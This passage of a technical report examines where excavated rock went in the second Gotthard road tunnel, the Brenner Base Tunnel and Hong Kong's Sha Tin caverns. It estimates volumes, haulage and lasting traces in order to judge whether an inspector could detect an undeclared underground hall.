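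Even after this work, the researchers could not closely compare the rock dug with the rock delivered over short periods, because the site measured its aggregate and much of its waste only once a month. By 2008 the faces were also more than 15 kilometres from the portal, too far for the researchers to match the account's inputs and outputs even over a whole year.

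## The second Gotthard road tunnel and Lake Uri: rock placed in a lake and used to reshape land

Lake Uri, the southern arm of Lake Lucerne, received 2.5 million tonnes of rock from the base tunnel. Barges are now adding more, mostly from the second Gotthard road tunnel. The existing road tunnel runs 16.9 kilometres from Göschenen in canton Uri to Airolo in canton Ticino, with one lane in each direction. The Federal Roads Office is building the second tunnel beside it so that traffic can keep moving when the first closes for repairs.

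### The plan and the state of the work

Implenia's *Sustainable use of excavated material at the Gotthard* lists three uses for the rock. Processing plants turn about 1.8 million tonnes into new building material. Another 1.9 million tonnes are used to reshape the land at Airolo and cover the motorway there, and 3.5 million tonnes go into Lake Uri. These add up to 7.2 million tonnes, the reusable part of the 7.4 million total, according to Verkehrshaus' *Grossbaustelle im Herzen der Alpen*.

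The other 0.2 million tonnes are probably polluted rock. In its 2017 answer to questions from parliament, *Interpellation Simon Stadler, Altdorf, zu Verwendung des Ausbruchmaterials der zweiten Gotthard-Strassenröhre*, Uri's cantonal government expected about 150,000 tonnes of slightly polluted material in Uri's landfills and a similar amount in Ticino. Rock containing asbestos goes to a landfill at Airolo. Swissinfo reports that workers there spray and cover it to hold down the fibres.

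The tunnel's dimensions account for only part of the total. *Die zweite Röhre des Gotthard-Strassentunnels* (Oppliger, 2025) gives the diameter of the boring machines as 12.3 metres, so the face is 119 m². Over 16.9 kilometres, the machines would excavate 2.0 million m³ of rock, or 5.4 million tonnes at 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. The remaining 2 million tonnes must come from other digging, such as the links to the service tunnel and the large ventilation caverns described in TicinoNews' *Secondo tubo del San Gottardo* (2026). That is about 730,000 m³ of solid rock, well above the 500,000 m³ of the hypothetical underground space considered earlier. An inspector who knew only the length and width of the main tunnel could easily mistake rock from a declared ventilation station for evidence of a hidden hall.

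By 4 December 2026 crews had dug nearly 6,000 metres from the north and just under 1,100 from the south, 42 per cent of the tube, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Secondo tubo del San Gottardo* (2026). The southern machine had bored only 192 metres when about 2,000 m³ of rock came loose above its cutting head in June 2025, according to SOLID's *Tunnelbau in der Schweiz*. Crews dug a side passage to free it while continuing northwards with explosives. TicinoNews put the delay at about eight months. The roads office still expects the last breakthrough in 2028 and the opening in 2030.

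At 321 tonnes per metre, the main tube has so far yielded roughly 2.3 million tonnes of rock. The northern drive will be about 8.3 kilometres long and should yield 2.7 million tonnes. That is less than the 3.5 million tonnes planned for the lake, even if none of it is used for concrete. The plan therefore depends on a good deal of rock from side tunnels and caverns, or on deliveries from the south. Kanton Uri gives a maximum of 3.5 million tonnes, which is the most the lake could take without harm, and a minimum of 2.8 million for the scheme, so the final amount may well be lower than the published figure.

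### From the tunnel face to the barge

The northern machine cuts up to 8,700 tonnes of rock a day, according to Implenia. Oppliger gives a maximum planned advance of 190 metres a week, which at 321 tonnes per metre is also about 8,700 tonnes a day, so Implenia's figure most likely describes the best week the planners allowed for. Since starting on 14 February 2025, the machine has averaged about 9 metres or 2,900 tonnes a day, including stops, which is a third of the maximum.

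The table compares the vehicles that could carry this rock, using the 25-tonne lorry from the earlier example.

| Vehicle | Load (tonnes) | Loads on a peak day of 8,700 t | Loads for 3.5 million t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 25 | 348 | 140,000 |
| Goods train | 950 | about 9 | about 3,700 |
| Barge | 450 | about 19 | about 7,800 |

Lorries would make 696 movements on a peak day, counting empty returns, or about one every two minutes around the clock. Even at the machine's average rate, they would have to carry about 117 loads a day.

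The rock goes into ten 1,000-tonne silos at Göschenen and then onto trains. Oppliger allows for up to ten trains a day from Göschenen, with no more than seven going to the lake port at Flüelen, on weekdays only. Trains can also take rock from Göschenen to an unloading station at Airolo. A gravel works nearby can make up to 20,000 tonnes of aggregate a week.

An observer at Flüelen would therefore see only part of the excavated rock. Seven trains a day, five days a week, carry 33,250 tonnes, while the machine could cut 60,900 tonnes in its best week. The trains would be easy to count, though. Seeschüttung Urnersee's announcement *Startschuss für Probeschüttungen erfolgt* (2023) warned residents that each train would briefly close a road and a pedestrian crossing four times.

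At the port, a conveyor carries the rock from the railway to the barges. Implenia says barges of up to 450 tonnes leave every quarter of an hour. Gotthard rock alone cannot sustain that rate all day, because at 1,800 tonnes an hour the barges would clear seven trainloads in less than four hours.

Rock from a second tunnel now goes into the same lake. The Sisikon tunnel, on the road along the eastern shore, sends part of its rock by conveyor straight to a new loading point at Dorni, which opened in early October 2026. Rock from another Sisikon work site travels by lorry to a harbour, where barges collect it. Baublatt's *Dritte Verladestelle für Urner Seeschüttung geht in Betrieb* (2026) gives a combined rate of just over 12,000 tonnes a day for all three loading points, equal to 480 lorry loads. Barges cannot sail to the dumping site in winds above 80 kilometres an hour, so the silos at Dorni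 hold about three days' output to keep the tunnelling going.

### How to put rock in a lake

Swiss law permits builders to place clean excavated rock in lakes, and the Federal Office for the Environment (BAFU) published separate guidance on the practice (Wüest, Ramisch and Hefti, *Matériaux d'excavation non pollués*). The legal duty to reuse clean rock also favours the practice, and BAFU says landfill space is becoming scarce.

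The project tested its method from April to June 2023 with about 100 trainloads, or 100,000 tonnes, of machine-cut gneiss and granite. Barges sailed into a U-shaped floating dock, which fixed their position, and dropped their loads to fill an old dredging hole. A skirt hanging from the dock about ten metres into the water guided the rock towards the bed and held back the cloud of fine particles. The crew also had movable barriers ready to protect the shore. Seeschüttung Urnersee's announcement quotes the barge company's operations manager as having had very good experience with the skirt during an earlier campaign, but gives no turbidity measurements.

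Fines settle more slowly in the lake's fresh water than in a fjord. If the Gotthard chips contain the 5 to 18 per cent of fines found in the Norwegian samples, 3.5 million tonnes of chips would bring 175,000 to 630,000 tonnes of fines into the lake. Most will sink with the coarser rock, but the skirt is only ten metres deep, and currents below it can still carry some fines away.

The roads office must keep the rock within the legal limits for pollutants, and environmental supervisors at the construction site check it. The lake project samples the water around the dumping site, and the canton's environment office oversees both. The Swiss Times' *Arsenic-containing rock from the Gotthard poured into the lake* reports that, despite these checks, the canton found raised arsenic levels during the trial in rock that was already in the lake. Crews stopped dumping and covered 3,000 tonnes of it with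 harmless material. A risk assessment found that such rock could go into the lake without exceeding the limits, but Uri decided to keep out all rock from the affected zones because the work was meant to restore nature.

The practice for the Sisikon tunnel is less strict, and the "clean rock" placed in the lake includes some limestone with natural arsenic, provided it is covered. Baublatt reports that barges drop this limestone inside the floating dock, away from the shore, and crews then cover it with other rock. The project says extensive tests showed this to be safe under the prescribed precautions, and it regularly analyses the rock and the water.

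Conventional explosives leave nitrates in the rock, so canton Schwyz, which is building the Sisikon tunnel, chose an explosive based on hydrogen peroxide. This adds about 1 per cent to the contract price, according to Baublatt's *Neuer Sisikoner Tunnel* (2026). The builders of the nearby Morschach tunnel, whose rock becomes concrete aggregate, do not use it. Blasting also leaves behind the plastic tubing that sets off the charges. Sorting cannot remove all of it, and the rest floats until wind and waves carry it ashore. Workers patrol the river delta and the banks several times a week to pick it up.

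Rock blasted with the new explosive should lack the nitrogen compounds that otherwise distinguish blasted spoil from bored spoil, but someone trying to work out how a tunnel was dug could still identify blasted rock by the tubing left in it.

### The first islands and the lost shallows

The lake had natural shallows until people destroyed them. Engineers straightened the river Reuss, which enters at the southern end, from 1851, and gravel dredging began in 1905. The wide reed belt disappeared and waves eroded the shore by up to 300 metres, according to the Swiss environmental training organisation sanu. Uri's voters passed a law to restore the delta in 1985. By 1992 the canton had shortened the river's artificial channel by about 300 metres and opened side arms.

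The first dumping campaign, from 2001 to 2008, used more than 2.5 million tonnes of rock from the Gotthard Base Tunnel and a bypass tunnel at Flüelen. It created three islands for wildlife and three for bathers. Seeschüttung Urnersee reports only 1.8 hectares of new shallows besides the islands. At a loose density of 1.8 tonnes per cubic metre, the base tunnel's rock alone would cover that area to a depth of 77 metres, so most of the rock must lie under the islands and on slopes that descend into deeper water.

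The present campaign should create seven hectares of shallows for 62 million francs, according to SwissCommunity's *The Reuss delta where nature and the economy exist in harmony*. Bluewin's *The final stage of lake filling in Lake Uri begins* gives the amount of rock as around five million tonnes, which is about 2.7 million cubic metres when loose. The project's statement that 100,000 tonnes is 2 per cent of the total implies the same tonnage. The SwissCommunity article gives 4.9 million cubic metres, almost certainly a mistake for tonnes.

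Evidence for the ecological benefit is thin. *Gotthard rock for bathing belles* (2015), a tourism text, mentions some 200 plant and 70 bird species and describes the islands as shielding the shore from storm waves, which could plausibly help plants return. But a species count cannot measure the gain without a comparable count from before 2001, and removing the river channel would have changed the delta even without the islands. Marti's *Gotthard Second Tube* (2024) also credits the new fill with better water quality, but Marti is a construction company with an obvious interest in that result. The best-documented finding from the monitoring is an unwelcome one, the arsenic found in 2023.

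### A raised landscape at Airolo

The original plan was to put the rock from the southern side in the old pit at Biasca or in Lake Lugano. Airolo and the canton of Ticino asked for a covered motorway instead. The canton of Uri puts the cost of the covered motorway at about 100 million francs, including the rebuilt junction. The roads office had budgeted 20 million for the junction and added 30 million for the new disposal plan, which left Ticino to pay the other 50 million.

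Four members of Uri's parliament wanted to know why their canton had not asked for something similar. The government replied that covering a motorway with rock requires an artificial tunnel to support it, and that too few people live beside Uri's motorway to justify the expense. Of the 16 municipalities that answered a request for ideas, ten had no use for the rock. The government also feared that further delay would lead the roads office to consider other deposit sites, which would alter the landscape without benefiting anyone in Uri.

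Marti expects the work at Airolo to remove a viaduct and add green space, but prints the area as "160 00 m²", which could mean 16,000 or 160,000. The larger area is much more likely. At the densities measured at the Follo Line, 1.9 million tonnes of rock make about 850,000 m³ of rolled fill, which would stand 53 metres high over 16,000 m² and about 5 metres high over 160,000 m².

The new ground will probably remain as long as the motorway does, and elevation maps from before and after the work will show the change clearly. But the volume calculated from the difference between the maps will be larger than the volume of rock, because the raised surface also covers the hollow gallery around the road. A surveyor would have to subtract the gallery's volume before converting the rest into tonnes.

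### What the lake keeps

The six islands, in place since 2008 at the latest, are the most visible change and appear in any aerial photograph. As at Biasca, the amount of change a comparison shows depends on which older map is used. A map from 1913, the year whose shallows the project aims to restore, might differ little from the finished lake, while one from 2000 would show none of the islands. The islands may not keep their shape without maintenance, since waves have already removed 300 metres of land along this shore.

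The changed lake bed should last longer, because most of it lies below the reach of waves, but it is much harder to see. In clear water the new shallows may appear as pale patches in photographs. Measuring the deeper rock requires sonar and a depth chart from before the dumping. Even then, the survey would measure the combined volume of material from several sources. Baublatt's *Hochwasserschutz* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the lake has received debris that storms washed into a stream's retaining basins. The Reuss also carries sediment into the lake. Soft mud may sink under the added weight, in which case the survey would underestimate the volume of fill.

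The water stays cloudy only during dumping and until the fines settle. A plume seen from above could help to locate a dumping site while barges are working, but a river in flood can also colour the lake, and the skirt hides much of the cloud. The plume is poor evidence of how much rock was dumped, because the amount of fines in the water also depends on the rock and the method.

The floating dock is also temporary. It arrived at the test site in late March 2023 and was due to leave at the end of June. The Dorni loading point should operate until the first half of 2030, and its conveyors, silos and landing stage are removable. The port at Flüelen existed before the main campaign and may well outlast it, so its presence alone is not evidence of a tunnel. Barge traffic is more informative while it lasts, because the hypothetical 500,000 m³ excavation would take 3,000 trips at 450 tonnes each.

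## The Brenner Base Tunnel: a side valley filled with rock

The Brenner Base Tunnel will carry trains under the Alps between Innsbruck in Austria and Fortezza in Italy. Its builders put most of the rock excavated in Austria into the Padaster valley, a side valley near Steinach in Tyrol. They finished the first full railway tube, about 55 kilometres long, in August 2026, according to UnserTirol24's *Erste durchgehende BBT-Haupttunnelröhre fertiggestellt* (2026). Two months later the project company, BBT SE, postponed the opening from 2032 to 2034, partly because it will turn the exploratory tunnel into a service tunnel, according to UnserTirol24's *1,2 Milliarden Euro mehr* (2026).

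### How much rock the valley takes

The provincial government's 2009 permit for the deposit (Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung, *Teilbescheid über die Erteilung der abfallwirtschaftsrechtlichen Genehmigung für die fünf Deponien*) allows about 7.7 million m³ of fill on 22.5 hectares. BBT SE's 2023 leaflet for walkers, *Padastertal circular hiking trail*, gives about 7.5 million m³ over a length of 1.4 kilometres. The permit's figures give an average depth of 34 metres. The greatest depth, 78 metres, is more than twice that because the valley is V-shaped and the fill thins out towards its sides.

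Orsi, Rapp and Burger, engineers who worked for BBT SE, write in *Errichtung und Überwachung hoher Böschungen von Tunnelausbruchdeponien beim Bau des Brenner Basistunnels* (2016) that the whole tunnel produces about 17 million m³ of spoil, all of which goes into the project's deposits. They do not specify whether this is the volume of rock in the ground, loose rock or rolled fill. The deposit capacities given in BBT SE's *The Brenner Base Tunnel* add up to about 15.8 million m³. If 17 million m³ were the volume of rock in the ground, it would make 20 to 22 million m³ of rolled fill, far more than the deposits could hold. The figure is therefore more likely to be a volume of fill. Padaster has 70 per cent of the capacity on the Austrian side.

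BBT SE does not appear to have published how much rock the valley held in 2026, but with one tube complete, the deposit probably holds most of its planned rock. The company could tip rock on each prepared area only after an official inspection, and Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung (2011) records the first approval in May 2011. The original permit allowed ten years of tipping, and Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung's *Bescheid* (2020) extended the deadline to 31 December 2025. Crews finished the first tube eight months after that date, so either the authority has granted another extension or the last of the rock went elsewhere.

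At the densities measured at the Follo Line, the full deposit would weigh about 17 million tonnes. Orsi and colleagues found a wider range in the two largest Austrian deposits, from 2.0 to 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. The upper value is about the density of solid rock, so it cannot apply to a whole fill. If the full range were possible, 7.7 million m³ of fill could have come from anywhere between 5.7 and 7.7 million m³ of tunnel. That difference of 2 million m³ is four times the volume of the hypothetical 500,000 m³ hall. An inspector would need a reliable average density for the fill before its volume could help reveal an undeclared hall of that size.

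### A small footprint with a stream in it

A 3-metre layer of rock with a volume of 7.7 million m³ would cover 257 hectares, more than eleven times the area of the Padaster deposit. A cone of the same volume with sides at 37 degrees would cover only 14 hectares but stand 161 metres high. Builders can fill a valley deeply because its slopes support the rock on both sides, so they have to make only the front stable on its own.

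The 22.5 hectares include a stream and the forest along it. The authority's nature-conservation expert counted 3.5 hectares of high-quality forest and 1.8 kilometres of stream among the losses, and calculated that reducing the fill by about 7 per cent would spare the most valuable part of the gorge. The expert also suggested using spoil to cover a stretch of motorway near Ahrental, much as Airolo later arranged for its own motorway, which could have kept about 2.5 million m³ out of the valley. The authority nevertheless approved the full volume.

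In 2014 the company's engineers expected to deposit about 12 million m³ in Austria because the rock was unsuitable as aggregate (Orsi, Burger and Nocker, 2014, in *Tunnelausbruchdeponie Padastertal*). But Murr, Cordes and colleagues describe how further tests led the builders of one section to recycle schist they had meant to dump. In 2020 the authority approved a plant beside the deposit to make aggregate for sprayed and structural concrete.

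In 2009 the nature expert pointed out that if BBT SE recycled a million cubic metres of rock, it would have to find other soil to complete the approved shape, and that collecting this soil from the surrounding area could take another ten years. The valley would then remain a building site for longer, unless the authority accepted a smaller fill. The finished deposit would also be a poor measure of how much rock came out of the tunnel, because a survey would count the imported soil as tunnel rock.

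### From forest to pasture

Work on a valley fill starts with clearing the trees. The permit let BBT SE clear 25.9 hectares of forest, 14.7 of them permanently, and set aside a place to store the topsoil. Geologists had to map the bare ground, especially wet patches, because water trapped under the fill could later make it unstable.

Before tipping rock into the stream bed, the builders had to move the stream. They built a large barrier across the upper valley to catch rocks and soil. About 100 metres further down, an intake leads the water into a diversion tunnel. In July 2012, shortly after crews finished the barrier, a storm struck Siegreith, the hamlet just below the deposit. BBT SE credits the barrier with protecting the hamlet.

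Groundwater still flows in from the valley sides, so the 2009 permit called for a drainage tunnel along the bottom, with drains on both sides. This tunnel lies under 78 metres of rolled rock and has to carry roughly 170 tonnes per square metre. The authority required pressure gauges in at least two places to check the actual load. In 2013 it approved changes to the diversion tunnel and the drainage, so the finished works may differ from these plans.

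Machines then spread the rock in layers 60 centimetres thick and roll each one. The deepest part needs somewhat more than 130 layers because rolling makes each one thinner. Sensors on the roller measure how firm the ground has become. Crews also check the density with test pits and a radioactive gauge, as at the Follo Line, and drop a weight on a steel plate to test the stiffness. Laboratory tests measure the force needed to make the material slide.

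The builders shape the surface slightly higher than its final level, because the fill will settle under its own weight. A new stream channel runs along the right side of the fill, looking downstream. The permit requires a sealing layer 1.5 metres thick under the channel. Processed tunnel rock can be used for this layer if tests show that it is impermeable enough. At the highest permeability allowed, water standing on the layer would seep down at about 9 millimetres a day. Large interlocking stones protect the channel from erosion, and rows of stones set in concrete cross its flatter upper part every 50 metres.

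BBT SE replants each section as soon as it is finished. Most of the surface is to become pasture with small groups of trees, and only a few areas will become forest again. The authority banned grazing for the first five years and told BBT SE to mow and fertilise the new grass during that time. It also controlled which plants the company could use. Tamarisk, a shrub, could come only from a neighbouring valley, because plants from further away would alter the local gene pool.

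### Belts through the mountain

Conveyors carry most of the 17 million tonnes of rock. Moving all of it by lorry, at 25 tonnes a load, would take about 680,000 loads, or 1.36 million trips including the empty returns. The belts run through a 950-metre tunnel from the excavation straight into the valley, where four towers drop the rock onto the fill. Wheel loaders and trucks then spread it. BBT SE built a separate 700-metre tunnel so that vehicles that still have to reach the site can bypass the houses.

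An observer counting lorries in Steinach would therefore learn as little as one in the Gotthard valleys would have. But walkers can watch rock moving on the enclosed belts from viewing platforms on a 5.4-kilometre circular trail laid out by BBT SE.

The rock at Padaster comes from several construction sections of the tunnel. The original plan took only 5.55 million m³ from the adjoining section, so an estimate of that section's excavation based on the size of the deposit alone could be almost 40 per cent too high.

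### What could go wrong

Most of the dangers involve water. If the drains become blocked, groundwater builds up inside the fill and pushes the grains apart. This reduces the friction between them, and a slope that was stable when dry can slide. Water flowing along a drain can also wash out fine particles and leave hollows. The permit required filters to prevent this, and required BBT SE to compare the water entering and leaving the drainage tunnel. A leak in the new stream bed would let water into the fill from above, so the company must also measure the stream's flow before and after each tributary.

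The fill erodes more easily than the ground it covers, and the new stream is steep. A flood could carry loose rock down to Siegreith. An avalanche could make this worse by pushing tree trunks into the channel, which would block it and force the water across the fill. The authority's expert on mountain streams thought that danger to life in the hamlet was conceivable but unlikely if the company built and maintained the protective works as planned.

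Water that passes through the spoil can pick up pollutants. BBT SE may deposit only unpolluted rock, but the authority tripled the usual limits for phosphate and for ammonium, nitrite and nitrate, which are typical residues of blasting. The spoil also contains a good deal of pyrite, an iron sulphide that forms acid when it meets air and water, and the authority asked for the concrete of the drainage tunnel to be protected from damage. Samples from a well below the deposit should show whether pollutants reach the groundwater.

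Surface water has already caused some problems. In April 2019 the authority ordered BBT SE to carry out a plan to fix them, and in 2020 it told the company to keep dirty surface water out of the drains under the fill. The 2020 decision does not mention a slide or pollution outside the site.

### What remains visible

Once grass covers the rock, a single aerial photograph will show a broad, fairly level pasture in a valley with steep wooded sides. A wide service road will climb the fill in hairpin bends. If the builders leave terraces on the front slope, these may show as parallel lines. The stream beside the fill will follow a regular channel with evenly spaced rows of stones. The young trees will all be about the same age. The drop towers will no longer be visible, because the authority requires BBT SE to remove at least the parts above ground.

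Each of these features can occur without tunnel rock underneath. Farmers clear forest for pasture, and engineers straighten streams and line them with stone for flood protection. The authority's nature expert noted that other side valleys nearby have open farmland like that planned for Padaster. Together, the features could lead an experienced analyst to suspect a fill, but one photograph cannot show its depth or volume.

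Comparing the valley's present heights with its original ones would supply the missing figure for how much fill it holds today. The valley floor will stand up to 78 metres above its old level, which even a fairly crude elevation map should show. A consistent height error of one metre across 22.5 hectares would change the estimated volume by 225,000 m³, about 3 per cent of the total. PhotoSat gave an accuracy of 30 centimetres for its satellite survey, and a consistent error of that size would change the estimate by less than 70,000 m³.

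The old map may show the ground too high, because forest covered much of the valley and maps made from photographs often record the treetops instead. If the trees were 20 metres high across the 14.7 hectares of permanent clearing, a surveyor could miss as much as 2.9 million m³ of fill. Laser scanning from aircraft avoids most of this error because some of the pulses pass between the branches and reach the ground.

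An inspector could also compare the new surface with the approved design. The rock from the hypothetical hall would make about 650,000 m³ of fill and raise the whole Padaster deposit by an average of 2.9 metres. A survey could easily measure that rise, but the inspector would need the latest plans. BBT SE obtained permission in 2016 to change the shape of the fill and raise the stream bed, so an inspector using an outdated plan could mistake an approved change for undeclared rock.

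The raised valley floor will outlast the first generation of trees unless erosion or later digging removes it. In 2009 the nature expert expected the stream to take at least 15 years to recover, and the forest more than 50. The expert thought the damage to the landscape as a whole might fall to a moderate level after at least 100 years, but that the fill would always look out of place. BBT SE's *The brenner base tunnel* describes the company's deposits as fitting into the landscape without disfiguring it. The expert made these forecasts before construction, but the company has a clear interest in the more favourable description.

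The written records may last as long, but they contain errors. The 2009 permit gives the area of cleared forest as 258,590 m² in one place and 285,590 m² in another. Its geological finding for Padaster names a different site, Europabrücke, as suitable for the deposit, probably because someone copied the text from another section. Europabrücke was one of the five deposits approved in 2009 but is missing from BBT SE's later list, so a permit alone does not prove that anyone tipped rock there. Upkeep at Padaster should produce further records, because the authority requires BBT SE to clear dead wood from the slopes above the stream every year for as long as the fill exists.

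## The Sha Tin caverns in Hong Kong: rock taken through a city and sold

Builders in a dense city have to send most of their rock elsewhere because they have no side valley like Padaster to fill. In Sha Tin, a built-up district of Hong Kong, the government is moving a sewage works from the waterfront into caverns under a hill called Nui Po Shan, which will free 28 hectares for other uses. The planners intended to remove almost all the rock by lorry, most of it for use in concrete or as fill on other building sites.

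The Legislative Council's *搬遷沙田污水處理廠往岩洞* (2020), a funding request, describes five caverns up to 32 metres wide and 33 metres high, with 2.6 kilometres of roadway. The Drainage Services Department's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to Caverns* puts the complex's total volume at about 2.3 million m³, more than four times that of the hypothetical 500,000 m³ hall.

### An unstated swell factor

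*Waste Management Implication*, a chapter of the project's environmental impact assessment (approved in 2016), gives the expected amount of rock as "bulk volume", which almost certainly means loose volume.

| Source of rock | Grade II granite or better (m³) | Grade III granite (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Caverns | 3,317,367 | – |
| Access tunnels | 165,339 | 138,814 |
| Ventilation tunnel and shaft | 53,359 | 781 |
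| Portals and access road | – | 64,060 |
| Total | 3,536,065 | 203,655 |

Hong Kong engineers grade granite from I (fresh) to VI (weathered to soil). They expected all the cavern rock to be Grade II or better, but only 54 per cent of the rock from the access tunnels, which have to pass through weathered ground near the surface. The caverns lie deep in a hill that the planners chose partly because they had found no faults in it, according to the assessment's *Project Description*.

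The waste chapter gives no swell factor. Dividing the caverns' 3.32 million m³ of loose rock by their volume of 2.3 million m³ gives 1.44, a little below the Army manual's 1.50 for blasted rock and far below the 1.72 for granite in the US highway table. But the loose volume dates from 2016 and the cavern volume from 2020, and parts of the design changed in between. The ventilation tunnel in the 2020 plan is 660 metres long, about 12 metres wide and 10 metres high, so digging it would produce up to 79,000 m³ of solid rock. In 2016 the planners expected 54,000 m³ of loose rock from the ventilation tunnel and shaft together. If the size of the caverns also changed, 1.44 may not be the swell factor for either design.

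The weight is easier to check. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, the rock excavated from the caverns would weigh 6.2 million tonnes, and the second access tunnel and the ventilation tunnel could bring the total to 6.7 million. The Development Bureau's *Proposed creation of one permanent post of Chief Engineer* (2020), which also covers funding for the caverns, estimates that this stage will produce 6.31 million tonnes of construction waste, all but 0.11 million tonnes of it rock, soil or concrete. The 6.7 million total is about 6 per cent higher than that estimate, a much smaller difference than the one between handbook swell factors for granite.

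### Many faces at once

Crews blast the caverns because they had to be at least 24 metres wide, and the largest tunnel boring machine in the world was about 17 metres across when the planners compared methods. After each blast, crews clear the broken rock and support the new roof with bolts and sprayed concrete before drilling again. The length of this cycle depends largely on how long drilling and clearing take.

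A metre of wide cavern yields far more rock than a metre of tunnel. A cavern 32 metres wide and 33 metres high has a cross-section of up to 1,056 m², nearly nine times the 119 m² of the second Gotthard road tunnel. Crews normally excavate the top of such a cavern first, then remove the rock below in steps, much as in a quarry.

Crews can also dig in more places at once in a group of caverns than in a tunnel. A tunnel driven from both ends has two faces, unless the builders dig side accesses as they did at the Gotthard. Five parallel caverns joined by cross-tunnels can have ten or more faces, so one crew can clear rock while another drills.

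The number of faces crews can work at once depends on the supply of explosives. Hong Kong's Mines Division normally delivers once a day. The planners estimated that with these deliveries alone, crews could work so few faces that the project would take at least ten years longer. They therefore planned a temporary explosives store on the hill, with fences, round-the-clock guards and enough stock for a few days.

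Blasting releases rock in batches. If a crew advances a 300 m² face by four metres, the blast breaks 1,200 m³ of rock, or 3,240 tonnes, within seconds, and removing it takes 130 lorry loads. A temporary stockpile lets lorries leave at a steady rate even if crews blast at irregular times.

The assessment allowed three years for blasting the caverns. Over 900 working days, that is about 2,600 m³ of solid rock a day, or just over two such blasts. Three days' output would make a heap of about 11,000 m³, covering less than a third of a hectare if piled 4 metres high. The planners named a works area, Area 73, as a possible stockpile site and wanted the contractor to remove sorted material promptly. Millions of tonnes can pass through a heap that hardly changes size, so the heap's size in occasional photographs would reveal little about the size of the caverns.

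### Why the rock went by road

The planners considered using a conveyor and barges, as at the Gotthard. But the nearest suitable pier was at the old sewage works, across a river channel about 200 metres wide, and a conveyor would have needed extensive structures to cross it. The barges would then have had to travel a long way, through a windy stretch of water near Tseung Kwan O that the planners judged unsuitable, especially in the typhoon season.

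They chose lorries instead. These were to carry good granite along Tai Po Road, through the Shing Mun Tunnel and along Tuen Mun Road to Lam Tei Quarry, in the west of the territory. Soil and poorer rock would follow much of the same route to a public fill bank at Tuen Mun.

The waste chapter gives a peak of 1,260 vehicles a day, but it gives no hourly figure and does not specify whether an empty return counts separately. The caverns would average 6,900 tonnes a day over the 900 working days, which is 276 loads of 25 tonnes, or 552 movements counting empty returns. If the 1,260 are movements, lorries would carry 15,750 tonnes on a peak day, more than twice the caverns' average, or 31,500 tonnes if they are loads, more than four times the average. They seem more likely to be movements, although the total also includes soil and other waste. Over a ten-hour day, 1,260 movements would mean 126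 an hour, or about two a minute.

The cavern blasting that produces this traffic started later than planned. The assessment scheduled it for February 2020 to January 2023, but the main contract began only on 5 July 2021. In June 2022 crews were digging tunnels and still building the explosives store, according to Lam Environmental Services' *Monthly Environmental Monitoring & Audit Report* (2022). The Legislative Council's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to caverns* (2024) gives 2026 as the expected date for substantially completing the caverns.

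The fitting-out is now under way. On 27 January 2026 the government signed five contracts worth about HK$9.4 billion for the treatment plant inside the caverns (Drainage Services Department, *Contracts signed for DSD's Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works*, 2026). A further consultancy contract, awarded in June, should run until October 2030 (Drainage Services Department, *Integrated Delivery Partner (IDP) Services for the Remaining Works*, 2026). Neither announcement mentions whether the digging has finished.

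The government expects the old sewage works to close in 2029. Its demolition and the other remaining works should then send about 984,000 tonnes of rubble and soil to public fill sites, or some 39,000 lorry loads.

### From the gate to the buyer

In October 2020 some legislators asked how the government would deal with the excavated rock. By default, surplus material becomes the contractor's property when it leaves the site. The contractor can therefore sell the rock, but also has to deal with whatever nobody wants. The Development Bureau expected the 6.31 million tonnes to go to these places:

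| Destination | Million tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other construction or suitable sites | 5.02 | 79.6% |
| Public fill facilities, for later reuse | 1.04 | 16.5% |
| Reuse on site | 0.14 | 2.2% |
| Landfill | 0.11 | 1.7% |

The funding papers do not name buyers or give prices. They show that the contractor had the right to sell the rock and good reason to do so, but not how much of the 5.02 million tonnes was sold.

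In 2016 the planners expected Lam Tei Quarry to crush the good granite into concrete aggregate. The 2020 plan includes an enclosed crushing plant with a dust collector on its exhaust. Crushing rock before it leaves the site would let some lorries drive straight to users instead of stopping at a quarry first.

Public fill facilities take clean rock, soil and broken concrete from many projects and are usually part of land reclamation schemes. Rock from Sha Tin may therefore end up under new land by the sea, mixed with material from other sources, as happened in Lake Uri.

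Disposal charges encourage contractors to find users for the rock. A public fill facility charges HK$71 a tonne and a landfill charges HK$200. A contractor who gives rock away saves the HK$71, and would still save money by paying a user less than that to take it, if the haul is no longer than the trip to the fill facility. For 5.02 million tonnes, avoiding the HK$71 charge saves HK$356 million, about 5 per cent of the HK$7.2 billion budget for the cavern complex. Giving rock away can therefore make commercial sense, so an inspector should not assume that every delivery produced a sales invoice.

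### How much rock a city can use

A local market can absorb the rock only if there is enough demand. If crews dug the caverns over about four years, the 5.02 million tonnes would average roughly 1.25 million tonnes a year. At the Ceneri, it took 1.3 to 1.4 tonnes of blasted rock to make a tonne of aggregate. With the same losses, a year's rock from Sha Tin would make about 930,000 tonnes of aggregate, enough for some 520,000 m³ of concrete.

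As a very rough estimate, the caverns could supply the rock for about 7 per cent of Hong Kong's concrete. This assumes that the city's 7.5 million people use concrete at the world average rate of around a cubic metre each per year, based on cement production of about half a tonne per person. Roads and reclamation would add to the demand. The city could probably use this much rock, though quarries and importers would sell less while the supply lasted.

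A smaller place would struggle to use even much less rock. The 500,000 m³ hall, dug over two years, would yield 675,000 tonnes a year, enough to make concrete for about 280,000 people at the same rate of use. In a thinly populated area, most of the rock would have to travel a long way or go into a heap.

The rock also has to be good enough to sell. Sha Tin's is unusually good, with nearly 95 per cent of the expected granite at Grade II or better, whereas AlpTransit classed only 36 per cent of the Gotthard rock as fit for making concrete aggregate. Haulage adds to the price of every tonne, so a buyer with a closer quarry will pay less for rock from across the city.

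The rock must also arrive when somebody needs it. The planners found that the busiest period of excavation did not match the provisional schedules of other projects that might need fill. A quarry or fill bank can store rock until a buyer is ready, but this requires more land and handling. The planners regarded export to mainland China as a last resort.

### Tickets instead of a heap

If buyers take the rock, Sha Tin will have no equivalent of the Padaster deposit. The explosives store is temporary, and the contractor can dismantle the crushing plant and clear the stockpile when the work ends. The access tunnels and ventilation shaft will still show that there is something under the hill, but not how large it is, so the best evidence of the volume excavated will be in the records.

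Under a government circular, projects that produce at least 50,000 m³ of construction and demolition material need a management plan, which a committee must approve before detailed design begins. The hypothetical hall would exceed that threshold ten times over, though a private or military builder may not have to follow rules written for public works.

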